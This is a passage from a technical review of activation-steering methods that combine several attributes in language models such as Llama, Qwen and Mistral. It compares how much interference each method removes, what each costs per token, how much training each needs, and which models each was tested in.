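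The single-attribute scores allow a rough estimate of how much jointly trained gates lose to interference. Each pair joins one language and one behavior. With gates trained separately, the nine languages averaged 93.1 alone and the fourteen behaviors averaged 78.3. Taking the harmonic mean of the language average and each behavior's score, then averaging over the behaviors, gives about 82.5 for pairs without interference. Jointly trained gates also scored 82.5. The same calculation for constant strengths gives about 73, but those pairs scored 49.6, a loss of roughly 24 points. Separately trained gates lose about 18 points.

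By this estimate, training the gates together removes essentially all interference on these pairs. The estimate leaves out differences between languages and counts the relevance of the answer twice. Joint training could also have improved some hard behaviors, which would hide losses on others.

### The methods side by side

The table lists the best available measurement for each method and who made it. The sources of interference are overlapping directions (overlap), unequal vector lengths (lengths), over-steering, and effects of later layers or training data (later layers). Cost is a rough count of the extra multiplications per token when steering Llama-3.1-8B on two attributes.

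| Method | Sources it addresses | Interference removed or left | Measured by | Retraining for a new attribute | Extra cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | none | keeps 59% of the single-trait effect with two traits, 33% with three | Ghasemi and colleagues | no | 8,000 |
| Symmetric orthogonalization | overlap | largest side effect falls by 7% to 15% | Bhandari and colleagues | no, but recompute the vectors | 8,000 |
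| Setting positions jointly | overlap (partly), lengths, over-steering | sensitivity to the other trait falls by 45% | Ogasawara and colleagues (developers) | no | 25,000 |
| MAT-Steer | overlap, lengths, over-steering | overlap penalty adds 2.25 points on TruthfulQA | Nguyen and colleagues (developers) | yes | 30,000 |
| MSRS | overlap | keeps 94% to 104% of single-attribute gains with two attributes, 31% to 67% with five | Jiang and colleagues (developers) | yes | 100,000 |
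| ORBIT | overlap, lengths, over-steering | keeps 89% of the single-trait effect with two traits, 71% with three | Ghasemi and colleagues (developers) | no | 4 million |
| Dynamic Activation Composition | over-steering | no comparison with single attributes | – | no | three more passes through the model |
| Gates trained together | lengths, over-steering, later layers | pairs score about what single attributes predict | Gurgurov and colleagues (developers) | yes, for every combination | 500,000 |
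| K-Steering | overlap (only if directions vary by token) | keeps 23% of the single-trait effect with two traits, none with three | Ghasemi and colleagues | yes, once for the whole list | 2 million |

The percentages for plain addition, ORBIT and K-Steering come from the same tests on TraitFactory in Llama-3.2-3B, so they can be compared with one another but not with the other rows. K-Steering's percentage is calculated from a small effect, because K-Steering raised the rating of single traits by only 0.47 points, while ORBIT raised it by 2.56.

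The figure for MAT-Steer may overstate what the overlap penalty does by itself. When Nguyen and colleagues added the penalty to a version that had only the distribution-matching objective, accuracy rose by 0.55, from 53.82 to 54.37. Adding the sparsity penalty instead raised accuracy by 2.91.

### What steering costs

K-Steering needs much more computation at run time than plain addition, because it computes a gradient at every token. Ghasemi and colleagues argue that the same is true in comparison with methods that use only matrix operations in general. But ORBIT needs about twice as many multiplications as K-Steering with its original network of 256 units, because ORBIT edits activations twice in each of 32 layers, while K-Steering makes one edit in one layer.

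Neither overhead matters much. A pass through an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, so every method except Dynamic Activation Composition, which needs extra passes, adds less than 0.1% to that computation. Jiang and colleagues measured far larger slowdowns for plain addition and MSRS, probably because each edit interrupts the model's optimized code.

The methods differ more in how much training they need. Gurgurov and colleagues needed 248.5 seconds on one GPU to train the gates for one attribute and another 273.5 to adapt the gates for a pair, so a pair takes about 13 minutes from scratch. All 126 pairs in one model take about 11 hours, not counting the search for the best training settings. K-Steering trains one classifier for its whole list of attributes. With ORBIT, orthogonalized vectors or jointly set positions, a developer who adds an attribute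 only has to collect activations for it and redo some linear algebra.

### The models tested

The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Method | Models in which its developers combined attributes |
|---|---|
| MAT-Steer | Llama-3.1-8B (base and chat versions), Qwen2.5-7B |
| Setting positions jointly | Llama 2 7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B |
| MSRS | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B |
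| ORBIT | Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B |
| Dynamic Activation Composition | Mistral 7B |
| Gates trained together | Gemma-2-2B and 9B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-3B, 7B and 14B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B |
| K-Steering | Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B |
| Plain addition with a layer for each vector | Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, Qwen2.5-14B and 32B |

Of the work covered here, only Kang and colleagues combined attributes in models above 14 billion parameters. They placed each vector at its own layer and used plain addition. None of the methods designed to prevent interference has a published combination result at that size. Even among small models, the ranking of methods can depend on the model. On the language pairs, plain addition scored 63.5 in Qwen-2.5-14B and ORBIT 53.2, but in Mistral-7B plain addition scored 24.3 and ORBIT 47.0. Several of these methods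 have been tested in only one or two models, and those comparisons could easily have come out the other way in different models.
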